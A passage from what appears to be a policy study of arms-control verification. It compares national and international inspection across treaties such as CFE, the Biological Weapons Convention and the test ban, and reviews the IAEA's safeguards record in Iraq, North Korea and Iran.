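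Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could, in principle, remove the trade-off. If inspectors reported only whether a state was complying, and nothing else leaked, the state could safely give them whatever access they needed. The model implies that an agreement would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This argument applies equally to two rivals and to 193 states. If governments believed an inspectorate could work this way, bilateral treaties should often use international inspectors, but they almost never do.

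### Reasons to keep inspection in national hands

The most obvious reason for this reluctance is that secrets may get out. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The CIA penetrated its inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, according to the research on which Coe and Vaynman rely. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so the inspectors needed access to the people who knew how he was guarded. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections.

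UNSCOM was an extreme case, because the United States was trying to overthrow the government under inspection. Still, any state that accepts international inspectors has to consider who else might receive their notes. It may also fear that inspectors who favour its rival will find evidence of the rival's cheating and not report it.

A government that relies on a shared inspectorate gives up some control over where inspectors go, what equipment they use and when they raise a concern. Powerful states can limit this loss. Koremenos notes that they may demand extra votes in an organisation or impose on others monitoring that they do not accept themselves. When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions. According to Chayes, these included a right to refuse challenge inspections on national security grounds and a ban on taking samples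 out of the country. She warned that other states would copy such exemptions. These exemptions let a powerful state keep much of its control, but they weaken the shared system for everyone.

Doubts about the competence of international organisations are sometimes justified. Ifft writes that some have too little money for the training and equipment their staff need. Chayes points out that such organisations have to buy time on satellites because they cannot afford their own. If a state knows when a satellite will pass overhead, it can stop any forbidden work until the satellite has gone.

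States with good intelligence have a further reason to prefer their own information. Sharing it may reveal how they obtained it, and the risk is greater when an inspectorate has staff from many countries. In the 1970s France proposed giving international organisations good satellite imagery, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union supported the idea. Ifft also describes the United States as welcoming international bodies' work when it supported American conclusions and belittling it when it did not.

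National intelligence and international inspection can work together. Ifft suggests that governments could direct inspectors to a suspicious site without saying how they learned of it. Such tips would be less persuasive than evidence, but inspectors would learn over time which governments' tips were reliable. The test-ban treaty already allows parties to base an inspection request on their own technical information as well as on data from the shared monitoring system.

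### When each kind of inspector makes sense

These arguments suggest that party-on-party inspection should survive in some multilateral treaties. The table lists the conditions that favour it and those that favour a shared inspectorate.

| Condition | Favours party-on-party inspection | Favours international inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalries | A few main rivals or two opposing blocs | Many states that distrust many others |
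| National monitoring | The main rivals can detect most violations themselves | Most parties have little intelligence of their own |
| Secrets | Very sensitive sites, and little trust that an organisation would protect them | Less sensitive sites, or an organisation that all sides trust |
| Response to violations | One rival can respond alone | Many states have to agree on a response |
| Money | The main rivals can pay for their own inspectors | A few states will pay for inspectors who serve everyone |

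The need to protect secrets can favour a shared inspectorate or count against it. A perfectly discreet organisation would be most valuable at the most sensitive sites, but a leak would also do the most harm there. At a nuclear warhead site, for example, a rival that already has warheads would learn less about how to build one than a country that has none, so inspectors from many countries could be a greater danger than the rival's officers. The rival also risks retaliation if it abuses its access, because it has warheads of its own to protect. An international organisation has no warhead sites, so the threat of similar treatment would not deter it.

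If states want international inspectors, the cost F affects whether they should use an existing organisation or create a new one. An existing organisation with suitable skills has already paid much of F, so delegating to it can make sense even for a small group of states. A new inspectorate is easier to justify when no existing organisation has the skills, or when some parties distrust the obvious candidate.

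The number of parties is often correlated with these conditions. A treaty with 150 parties usually includes many states without satellites and members who need each other's support to punish a violation. A bilateral treaty has only one rivalry, usually the one between Washington and Moscow. The number of parties could therefore predict the kind of inspector even if negotiators never considered it.

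The two explanations lead to different predictions when a treaty has many parties but few rivalries, or few parties but many rivalries. Suppose 193 states sign a treaty but two of them have nearly all the weapons. A rule based on the number of parties predicts international inspectors. Based on the table, the two main powers might inspect each other instead, as the United States and China might under an AI treaty. Three poor neighbours that all distrust one another could have good reason to share an inspectorate, even though mutual inspection would involve only six relationships.

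The end of the Soviet Union was a small test of whether adding parties to a treaty changes how compliance is judged. Some of the commissions that handled disputes under US-Soviet treaties admitted Soviet successor states. According to Ifft, their procedures stayed the same, and the parties continued to judge each other's compliance. The rivalry that the treaties addressed still had two sides, even with more parties. This is only weak evidence, since governments may have seen no reason to redesign treaties that were already working.

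## Multilateral agreements without international inspectors

The texts of individual agreements show why the number of parties is a weak guide to who inspects. The table lists nine multilateral agreements under which no international inspectors make regular visits. The last row is the opposite case, two states that share an inspectorate. The table includes only exceptions, so it cannot show how common they are.

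| Agreement | Parties | Who inspects | What triggers an inspection | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | 22 at signature | National teams | A quota, part of it for challenge inspections | Each party, after talks in a consultative group |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 32, since the United States and Russia left | National flight crews, with host officials aboard | A yearly quota of flights | Each party, after talks in a consultative commission |
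| Vienna Document, 1990, last revised 2011 | 57 | National teams | A yearly quota | Each state |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 58, of which 29 can inspect | National observers | The inspecting state's own choice | Each party, with reports to an annual meeting |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | More than 90 | Any party, alone or with help | Doubts about an activity | Each party, then the UN Security Council |
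| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly 190 | No standing body | A complaint to the Security Council | Each party, then the Security Council |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | About 160 | A temporary team of experts | A decision by the parties | The meeting of the parties |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | About 110 | Nobody | No inspections, only requests for clarification | The meeting of the parties |
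| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 179 ratifications, not in force | Sensors now, inspectors after entry into force | A party's request, with 30 of 51 council votes | The organisation's council and conference |
| Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agreement, 1991 | 2 | A joint agency | A routine schedule | The agency's commission, with the IAEA checking separately |

### Quotas between blocs

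The CFE Treaty limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022), it was meant to make it harder for NATO or the Warsaw Pact to launch a surprise attack. If all 22 signatories had inspected one another, there would have been 462 inspecting relationships, which the negotiators avoided by setting quotas.

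The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* bases the number of inspections each state had to accept on its "objects of verification", typically a regiment, an air wing or a storage site with weapons that the treaty limited. Each state had to accept inspections equal to 20% of its objects in the first 120 days, 10% a year for the three years in which states got rid of surplus weapons, 20% over the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that.

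A state with 200 objects and no foreign troops would therefore receive 40 inspections in the first period and 30 a year in the long run. Up to 23% of those 30, or six visits, could be challenge inspections, in which a team picked an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the sites already open to inspection. The total depended almost entirely on the number of military units. More parties would have meant more teams competing for the same 30 visits, so the cost argument for a shared inspectorate was weak.

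Inspectors had to be nationals of a party, and the state that sent them paid for their travel to the border. No state could use more than half of another's yearly inspection quota. Each bloc decided how to divide its inspections among its members, and no state could inspect a member of its own bloc more than five times a year. Although there were 22 parties, the main rivalry was between the two blocs. An American study from the time of the negotiations, *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, describes the inspections simply as NATO visiting Warsaw Pact bases.

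The protocol also protected military secrets without a neutral inspectorate. The inspected state could declare equipment or a building a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. Disputes went to a Joint Consultative Group of all the parties, which had no inspectors and decided by consensus. Because the accused state had to agree to any decision, the group could clear up misunderstandings but could not find a state in violation.

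The CFE Treaty's protocol has separate rules for inspecting declared sites, challenge areas, the destruction of weapons and the conversion of aircraft. If the Uppsala coders counted each set of rules as a mechanism, the treaty alone accounts for four of the 20 multilateral party-on-party mechanisms in their data.

The Warsaw Pact had already collapsed when the CFE Treaty entered into force in 1992. National inspections continued, although the East-West confrontation that had prompted them was over. In a 1990s review, *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, Wallner judged the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and Open Skies largely ineffective against the new ethnic and religious conflicts. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it too. Neutral inspectors would not have settled the dispute, which was over Russian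 troops in Georgia and Moldova and the enlargement of NATO.

The Open Skies Treaty applied the quota idea to unarmed observation flights. Officials of the observed state fly along, the treaty limits the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and every party can buy copies of the pictures. A country without satellites can therefore get evidence without relying on an ally or an international inspectorate. But the two largest military powers have left the treaty, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

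The Vienna Document is a political commitment, not a treaty, among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Each state must accept up to three inspections of its territory a year, plus some visits to individual units. Once three states have used those inspections, no other state can demand one until January, even if troops are massing at a border. Separate governments therefore have an incentive to inspect early, whereas a central inspectorate could save a visit for when it was most needed. The document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Ukraine demanded one from Russia in February 2022, but Russia did not attend the meeting held to discuss it.

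The existence of two blocs explains the design of the CFE Treaty well and that of Open Skies fairly well. It explains the Vienna Document less well, since that agreement has kept national inspectors through three decades without two blocs of the old kind. Habit is probably part of the reason, as the armies already had trained inspectors. A new organisation would also have needed the consent of all 57 states, including those that preferred to keep using national inspectors.

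### Antarctica and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty lists 58 parties, 29 of which are consultative parties. These take part in decisions because they founded the treaty or do substantial research in Antarctica. Each consultative party can appoint its own observers under Article VII, which Britain reproduced in the *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*. The observers can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. The treaty sets no quota on inspections, and the host cannot refuse them.

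Few states use this right often. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* reports that Australia has carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, or about once every five years. But a single trip can include many sites. On one tour the program describes, the team visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones and a Russian tourist ship. The working stations belonged to 11 countries, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

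Observers report to the annual treaty meeting, but no administrative body oversees how states carry out the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty*. The founders deliberately left out permanent institutions. Seven of the 12 founding states claimed Antarctic territory, and some feared that an organisation with its own staff would weaken their claims. The treaty got a small secretariat only in 2004.

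This arrangement probably arose because there was little demand for anything more. Research stations hold few military secrets, so a host risks little by letting a rival visit. States with ships and stations in the region can also inspect their neighbours at little expense. Blocs cannot explain the arrangement, because any consultative party can inspect any other.

The parties later allowed for collective inspection in their 1991 environmental protocol. Article 14, reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 14*, allows the treaty meeting to appoint its own observers. But national teams have continued to carry out the inspections, sometimes jointly.

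The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the sea floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Any party can observe other parties' activities there, as long as it does not interfere. A party without the equipment to do this can ask another party for help or use procedures within the United Nations. If doubts remain, the states concerned must consult and may agree on an inspection, and a party that is still worried can refer the matter to the Security Council.

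In practice, only a few navies could have searched the deep ocean, which would normally be a strong argument for a shared inspectorate. But missiles on the sea floor had little military appeal for states that already had missile submarines, so few parties would have paid for an organisation to look for them.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention is a much harder case, because many of its members did want inspectors. The convention itself provides only for consultation among the parties and complaints to the Security Council, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). UNIDIR (2023) reports that each state has so far relied on its own resources to judge whether the others comply.

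Russia tried both procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States of funding banned work in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia called a formal meeting of the parties and then complained to the Security Council. In November the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. The United States, one of the accused, could also have vetoed it. Inspectors can help innocent states, as well as those that suspect a violation, by disproving false accusations. Zanders treats Russia's accusations as disinformation, but the convention had no inspectors who could visit the laboratories and show that they were false.

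The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had spent more than six years negotiating a protocol. By July 2001 the chairman had a 218-page compromise text that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said that no changes could make it acceptable. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks ended that summer.

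The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Many delegations had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. Mahley argued that it worked for chemical weapons because their immediate ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can visit all of these plants regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, he said, almost any reasonably sized facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

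Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them, and receives 50 visits a year. If a secret programme were at a random site, inspectors would have a 0.5% chance of visiting it in a given year. If the government put it at an undeclared site, as a careful violator would, routine visits would have no chance of reaching it.

Mahley also objected to what inspectors might learn at innocent sites. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its production line can reveal why the line is efficient. Rivals could make false accusations that a company could disprove only by giving up secrets. The United States thought it had the most to lose because it had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks.

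In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Supporters of the protocol thought that declarations, visits and investigations would together make a government less sure it could hide a weapons programme, though they did not expect visits to find every secret laboratory. They also thought the text already protected legitimate secrets.

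The large number of sites is a strong argument against relying on routine visits but a much weaker one against challenge inspections. A state that suspects a particular laboratory can name it, and the inspectors don't need a complete list of the others. The fear of losing secrets applies to both kinds of visit, so it seems to be the more general obstacle, at least for countries with large drug companies and biodefence programmes.

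Many people at the time blamed the United States for the failure. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway. They required consensus, and some participants were suspected of breaking the convention. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of germs and toxins, which could have made it legal to keep stocks for a weapons programme. At first it also wanted challenge investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease, such as the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk. Iran, India, Pakistan and China pressed for limits on Western export controls. One proposal from developing countries would have cancelled a year's random visits if enough states asked for technical assistance visits instead.

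Nobody can know what would have happened if Washington had accepted the text. But because the talks required consensus, Ward is right if even one other participant was determined to block it, and several might have been. The American objection ended the talks, but another country's objection probably could have done so too.

### Biological weapons talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group also decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the group's August meeting, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, but some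 of the hardest issues remained unresolved.

One of these is control over exports of biological materials and technology, which Ward described as a central dispute in the 2001 talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists it as still deeply contested.

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Even if that session fully succeeded, it would not create an inspectorate. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports agreement that a review conference in 2027 should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. In February delegates still disagreed about what that group should cover. The United States wanted to limit it to the convention's core bans, while many others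 wanted it to consider more of the treaty.

In September 2025, President Donald Trump promised the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025). Such a system might help identify suspicious purchases or research, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and governments would still have to agree on who that should be.

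### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions ban weapons that often injure civilians long after a war. Each party reports every year on its stocks, their destruction and the clearance of contaminated land. If another party doubts a party's compliance, it can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General and take the matter to a meeting of the parties. Under the mine treaty, that meeting can send a fact-finding team of up to nine experts, by majority vote if necessary. The cluster munitions treaty does not provide for such a team, although its parties can agree on further procedures.

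Neither treaty has a permanent inspectorate, and there was little pressure to create one. Mines and unexploded bomblets are visible to the people who live among them. Campaign groups collect reports of use and publish them each year. This fits Dai's account of agreements where victims can report violations. Stockpiles are harder for outsiders to see, but a small hidden stock of mines threatens other states much less than a hidden nuclear weapon does.

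The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. The states that did join had mostly decided that they could do without the weapons, so they had little reason to cheat. When some of them changed their minds, they left openly, and inspectors would have revealed nothing new. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal from the mine treaty that year because they feared Russia.

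### A test ban with dormant inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has detailed provisions for international inspections, but inspectors cannot yet carry them out. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network that monitors for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. More than 90% of the planned facilities are in operation, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT").

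Sensors can show that something exploded and roughly where, but they may not be able to show that a small underground explosion was nuclear. For such cases, the treaty allows a team to search up to 1,000 square kilometres. A party has to request the inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council have to approve it. This "green light" procedure makes an inspection much easier to block than under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

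No party can make such a request until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 named states, so any one of them can block inspections. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in 2026, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

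The gap matters in a current dispute. Late in 2025, Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. The sensors might miss a very small test, so the lack of a detection cannot settle the question. An inspection might settle it if the accuser could identify a site and win 30 votes.

Objections by powerful states are the clearest explanation for the inspectors' inactivity, but those states could block inspections everywhere because the negotiators required all the important states to ratify the treaty before it took effect. As a result, the inspectors cannot enter any country. If the treaty had required any 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the organisation could have been inspecting its members for years, though it would still have had no right to enter the United States or China.

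The sensor network could start earlier because signatories were willing to build and run it through a preparatory commission without waiting for the treaty to take effect. But *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring.

### An inspectorate for two states

Argentina and Brazil both had enrichment plants outside IAEA inspection, and neither had joined the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. After returning to civilian rule in the 1980s, they began to open their nuclear sites to each other. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro.

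ABACC is an inspectorate set up by treaty, but much of its work resembles two parties inspecting each other. It borrows most of its inspectors from nuclear institutions in Argentina and Brazil and sends each of them to sites in the other country. Inspectors work for ABACC while on a mission. The commission that runs the agency has two members from each country, so neither side can outvote the other.

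Argentina and Brazil had no financial reason to set up an agency, but they also had to convince other countries, including suppliers of nuclear technology, that neither was building a bomb, and private assurances to each other would not have been enough. In December 1991 they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA also inspects and reaches its own conclusions. ABACC may well account for some of the three bilateral mechanisms with international inspectors in the Uppsala data.

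### A better rule than the number of parties

A more accurate rule is that states use international inspectors when many governments need information they cannot easily get for themselves, and when the states with the most to inspect will let the inspectors in. Those states are more likely to consent if the inspectors have a manageable number of recognisable sites to visit and can check them without learning too much about anything else.

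Under the CFE Treaty, two alliances could get the information they needed from their own officers. Much of the evidence about compliance with the mine treaty was openly visible. ABACC had only two parties, but many others were interested in its findings. States strongly wanted a shared finding on compliance with the biological and test ban treaties, but they did not all consent to international inspections.

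The Vienna Document still doesn't fit this rule well. Its 57 participating states have never created a joint inspectorate, although many of them cannot monitor a large army on their own. This might be because Russia would probably have refused, but almost any exception to the rule could be explained by saying that a powerful state would have objected. That explanation is more convincing when the objection is on record, as it is for the biological weapons protocol.

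The rule also comes from the same treaties it explains, so it is easy to fit to them. A fairer test would apply Koremenos's method of separate coders to the Uppsala database. One group would record how many governments needed an answer, how many sites there were and which states objected. This would show whether those conditions predict the kind of inspector better than the number of parties does.

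## The operating record of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, is the largest example of many states relying on one inspectorate, the IAEA. The agency has inspected nuclear sites since 1962, and a few governments have tried to evade its inspections.

### From declaration to referral

The IAEA's system of checks is called safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any the state fails to declare.

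A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it. Plant operators then keep accounts of what arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

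The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the tricks these measures are meant to defeat. An operator might replace fuel rods with dummies, overstate shipments in the records, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Radiation measurements can expose a dummy, and the receiving plant's records can expose an overstated shipment. Borrowing is harder if the other plant's containers are under seal.

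Once a year the agency's staff draw a conclusion about each state. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. Staff can draw it only for states that have accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. For 2025 they drew it for 75 states, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. For roughly 95 others they concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. They could draw no conclusion for 11 states that still use an outdated agreement for countries with very little nuclear material.

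If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the Director General takes it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can vote separately on whether a state is in non-compliance and whether to report it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it for that breach until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

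### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the agency defines how large a loss they must be able to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts, and it takes these estimates into account when setting goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss.

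| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
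| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. If so, a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts before the next monthly check.

A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of nuclear material. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's 8 kg. He estimates that if the agency, which is already short of money, adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The threshold therefore depends partly on how much inspection member states will pay for.

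Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but inspectors measure 517 kg. The missing 3 kg is called "material unaccounted for". This need not mean theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 4 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable.

If inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 8 kg, or two standard deviations, false alarms stay at about 2%. A government that removed 8 kg would have a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. At a plant ten times as large with the same relative precision, the standard deviation would be 40 kg and the threshold 80 kg. Removing 8 kg would then have a less than 4% chance of setting off the alarm, hardly better than the false alarm rate. At very large plants the agency therefore cannot rely on an annual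 balance, and needs more frequent measurements as well as seals and cameras that would show someone taking the material out.

Separate items are easier to check than powders and liquids. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief has to empty four cans to get 8 kg. Inspectors who measure 16 cans at random have a 51% chance of picking at least one of the four. They would have to measure 44 cans for a 90% chance.

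### Staff, money and visits

The agency has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, but only a few hundred are inspectors. Many of the others work on reactor safety, medicine or technical assistance. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is an average of about 11 days for each of the roughly 1,300 places they visit, though a large reprocessing plant takes far more time than a university laboratory.

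Member states' dues fund the regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to safeguards. Some members pay late. According to an automated summary by AllMind AI, they owed about €135 million in late 2025, enough to put operations and salaries at risk.

### The exemption of the nuclear powers

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It obliges only its other members to accept safeguards, because safeguards are meant to show that a state is not turning nuclear material into weapons, and the treaty does not forbid these five from doing so.

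All five have nevertheless signed voluntary agreements. The state lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The agency's only general objective there is to detect whether the state removes material from them in breach of the agreement. It does not search for undeclared material. The offers were partly a response to West Germany and Japan, which worried in the 1960s that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while their American and British competitors escaped them.

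The NPT's negotiators obtained the consent of the nuclear-armed states, which had the most to inspect, largely by exempting them from mandatory inspection. The agency also has little reason to spend a tight budget on inspecting countries that already have nuclear weapons. Its record is therefore good evidence about inspecting states that have given up a weapon, but very weak evidence about whether international inspectors could check states that have kept it.

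### Detection, access and response

A safeguards system can fail at several points. Inspectors may miss a violation, suspect one but be unable to enter the site, or report one to governments that then do nothing effective. Better instruments help inspectors detect violations, but they do not get inspectors into a site or stop a government from vetoing a response.

| Case | Detection | Access | Response |
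|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Failed: inspectors missed a large secret programme | Not tested: the agency did not ask to visit the secret sites | None until after the Gulf War |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Worked: samples contradicted the declaration | Refused at two suspected waste sites | A Security Council request without sanctions |
| Iran, 2002–2015 | Late, and dependent on outside tips | Partial, and often delayed | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
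| Iran since June 2025 | The agency cannot account for the enriched uranium | Refused at the bombed sites | Referral to a divided Security Council |

These cases are a small and unrepresentative part of the agency's work. As far as anyone knows, no government has built a bomb by secretly removing declared material while inspectors were still visiting. Governments that wanted one used facilities outside inspection or ended the inspections. The accounting may deter theft, but the record would look the same if few governments had ever considered stealing from their own declared stocks.

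### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. In the 1980s Iraq was also secretly working on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Its main method was to separate uranium atoms with large magnets, a technique the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive UN inspections.

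The inspectors had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete, even though their agreement with Iraq also covered undeclared material. This was partly out of habit, because the agency and its members had come to treat safeguards as a check on declared sites.

Iraq also exposed a weakness in the timing of inspections, which were six months apart. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a single weapon, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. Inspectors visited again that November and found the fuel still there. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked, but the gap between visits gave Iraq some reason to think it might.

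In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, which separated the improvements it could make under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, some research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* says the notice is usually 24 hours but can be as short as two. The agency made 183 of these visits in 2018, or 6% of its 3,011 verifications.

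The protocol is optional. By mid-2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. It greatly improves the odds of detecting a secret programme, but in a country the size of Iraq, the right to visit a building at short notice is of little use until someone has identified which building to inspect.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

In 1992 North Korea let inspectors in for the first time under its NPT agreement. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the dust.

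Some of the plutonium from a reactor decays into the element americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium to plutonium shows when the plutonium was separated. The dust samples pointed to several separations over several years. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

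The waste probably held the answer. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden two waste stores. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, a rarely used procedure for visiting undeclared sites. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993 and referred it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 the United States negotiated a separate deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The agency monitored the freeze for eight years but still could not enter the waste sites.

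The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency has had no inspectors there since 2009 and, as El Balad reports, still cannot draw any conclusion about the country.

Inspectors succeeded at detection, finding the discrepancy within months by a method that North Korea apparently had not expected. But the agency could not force its way in, and the governments that might have applied pressure disagreed about how much to use. The finding still had some value, since it gave the United States a reason to negotiate and other governments grounds to believe it. The freeze that followed delayed the programme but did not end it.

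### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency investigated and found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. This time the Council demanded that Iran halt enrichment and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

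Under the 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of it in gas form, and the other side lifted sanctions. The agency could monitor enrichment continuously. It also gained access to uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to run a secret plant. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days. The Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution, which also said that it expected the agency to avoid hampering Iran's development and to take care to protect commercial secrets (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

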